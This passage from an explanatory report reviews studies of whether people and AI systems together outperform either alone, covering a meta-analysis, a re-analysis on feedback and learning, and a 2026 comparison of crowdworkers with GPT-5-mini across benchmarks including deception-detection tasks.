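Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues. In one of its tasks, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was right on 73% of the reviews, people alone on 55%, and people with the AI's advice on 69%. Guessing would get about 50%, so people alone could barely tell fake reviews from genuine ones and had little chance of recognising the AI's mistakes. With the advice, they got 14 more reviews right per 100 than they did alone, but 4 fewer than if they had always followed it. If they overruled the AI on 20 of those 100 reviews, for example, they would have been right on 8 and wrong on 12.

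In another task, people identified birds with the same interface and an equally accurate AI. People scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of them would have been right on about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People therefore got most of the possible benefit on the birds but none on the reviews.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. That may be true, but a simpler explanation also fits. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and these people may have mostly kept their own answers, as the radiologists did, while accepting just enough advice to do somewhat better than they would alone. This small gain would count as synergy if they were already better than the AI, but would still leave them below the AI if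 it was much better. The pooled data can't separate the two explanations because they contain average scores, not the individual cases in which people overruled the AI.

If people are poor at deciding when to trust the AI, a company can decide in advance how to divide the work between them. Only three of the experiments did this. In one, software classified the images on which it estimated it would be more confident than a person, and people classified the rest. Together they scored 84%, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In another, physical therapists corrected the features that an AI used to assess patients' exercises, which raised its accuracy from 87% to 93%. The therapists alone scored 75%. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were worse than summaries people wrote from scratch. The average effect across the three was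 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so this is weak evidence that dividing the work helps in general.

### Decisions and creative work

Decision tasks included classifying images, forecasting demand and diagnosing patients. In creation tasks, people produced something open-ended, such as a summary or a chat reply. Teams did better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.006). The gain on creation tasks was not itself statistically significant, partly because only 34 of the 370 results came from those tasks.

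Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work suits teams of people and AI because it combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can do. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each produced a complete answer to the same question, so they didn't divide the work.

The planner's weekly forecast is a decision task by their definition. The 24 results from tasks most like hers, in which people gave a number, averaged −0.81. With so few results, a few more experiments could change this average a lot, but it does not support the idea that people are especially good at adjusting forecasts of quantities.

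Teams averaged −0.59 with "shallow" models and −0.02 with deep learning models, but this doesn't show that people work better with models they can't read. Shallow models include both regressions that anyone can read and random forests, which are pattern-based. The two groups of experiments also differed in their tasks. Deep learning is common for images, and experiments with images had much better results than those with numbers.

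### Explanations and confidence scores

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers may want to spend less effort on them and more on the type of task and the division of labour.

The data don't fully support this conclusion about explanations, because the researchers recorded only whether participants received an explanation of the AI's output. A formula that people can follow to the answer, a bar chart that other software produced afterwards and a pair of similar past cases would all count the same. Yet in individual experiments, similar cases shown with their true answers helped people catch mistakes, while visible weights sometimes made mistakes harder to catch. If some kinds of explanation help and others do harm, their average effect can be close to zero even though the choice between them matters a great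 deal. The meta-analysis is good evidence against expecting synergy from just any explanation, but it can't show whether a planner would benefit from an interpretable model in particular.

The effect of showing people the AI's confidence scores is uncertain. Results were better on average when people saw the scores, but the intervals with and without them overlap so much that the data are compatible with both no effect and a useful benefit.

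### Whether participants could learn

A re-analysis of the same 74 studies gives another reason explanations may have seemed useless. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that most participants had no chance to learn in which cases the AI was reliable. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback, and those 10 supplied 98 of the 370 results.

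Berger and colleagues compared results with and without feedback, then repeated the comparison for experiments that showed explanations.

| | Average g without feedback | Average g with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| Experiments with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

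Berger and colleagues measured the evidence with Bayes factors, which here show how many times more likely the data are if feedback matters than if it doesn't. The Bayes factor was 2.4 for all experiments, which is weak, and 21 for those with explanations, which is strong by the usual standards. For experiments without explanations it was 0.59, close enough to 1 that the data hardly favour either possibility. They conclude that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check how reliable the AI is.

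A planner who sees that the learned model added seven bags for a holiday can't tell whether seven is reasonable. After seeing the actual sales beside each explanation for ten holidays, she might notice that the model always adds too many.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than a Bayes factor of 21 suggests. None of the studies randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so results with feedback may have been better for other reasons. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues added each of the original paper's moderators to the analysis in turn, but several small differences between the studies could together account for it. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. These came from at most four studies, according to the supplement to the preprint by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026). One large study, in which people classified reviews and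 answered law school admission questions, supplied at least 36 of the 98 results with feedback. The analysis shows that feedback with explanations probably does better than explanations alone, but it doesn't establish that the combination produces synergy, because the interval for the combination includes zero.

The true benefit could also be larger than these figures, because most studies reported one average for the whole session, including the early cases, before people had learned much. In three studies with data on each case, Berger and colleagues found that people followed a better AI more closely over time, but only when they had informative signals.

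Feedback is also much poorer in some jobs than in others. Hurricane forecasters get it within days, but planners and judges often never find out what would have happened if they had decided differently. Berger and colleagues expect delayed or noisy feedback to obstruct learning, so years on the job may not always make up for the limited time to learn in a short experiment.

All 370 results came from laboratory or online settings, and none of the participants were in the position of Tapestry's allocators. Roughly half of the results involved crowdworkers, who are paid for small online tasks.

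### A test with a newer model

The meta-analysis covers studies only up to June 2023, before most of today's AI systems existed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. More than 420 paid online participants answered 1,886 questions from nine existing collections. The model answered each question 20 times, and the researchers scored its most common answer. On one collection of factual questions it was right 98.3% of the time, so they left that collection out of the comparison below. They kept 952 of the remaining questions for the final test.

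| Questions | Majority of people right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that require a search (FACTS Search) | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| Long texts (QuALITY) | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench) | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 44.3% | 68.2% |
| Very difficult academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Deception (Hidden Agenda) | 83.3% | 81.7% |
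| Deception (SHADE-Arena) | 42.2% | 57.8% |
| Deception (Web of Lies) | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| All | 49.9% | 68.9% |

People did better on only one collection, Hidden Agenda, and there by a single question out of 60.

Xu and colleagues then had software choose between the two answers, using the people's answer only when the AI's confidence was low. The best version scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points, or about four questions, above the AI alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain that small. A test gives a false positive about 5% of the time even when there is no real gain, so the study can't distinguish this result from no gain. Picking the best of several versions may also have inflated the difference.

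The possible gain was much larger. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored about 78%. If their errors had been unrelated, people would have been right and the AI wrong on about 15% of the questions, but many questions were hard for both. The software also had little information for choosing between their answers, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

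People who saw the AI's advice had the same difficulty. On 122 questions where the AI was least confident, Xu and colleagues showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points on the questions the AI got right, but the 5.3-point rise on those it got wrong was not statistically significant. People tended to choose the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

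Another method broke each question into smaller ones and gave people the ones the AI was unsure about. This helped with long texts and factual searches, but not at all with detecting deception. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the AI produced questions about gardening and none about whether the other AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the average of −0.23, because in most of the older experiments a person made the final decision, whereas here software used the AI's answer for about 93% to 99% of the questions. That protected the team from the losses seen with the fake reviews, but it also left people little opportunity to contribute. The results fit the older finding that synergy is rare when the AI alone is clearly better than a person alone. With a stronger model than GPT-5-mini, the share of questions that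 only people get right would probably shrink further.

That prediction applies best to people like those in the study, who were not experts and had no information that the AI couldn't get. A chemist might do much better on the science questions. The planner's situation differs more, because the model's data will not include the news about the rival shop, however good the model becomes.
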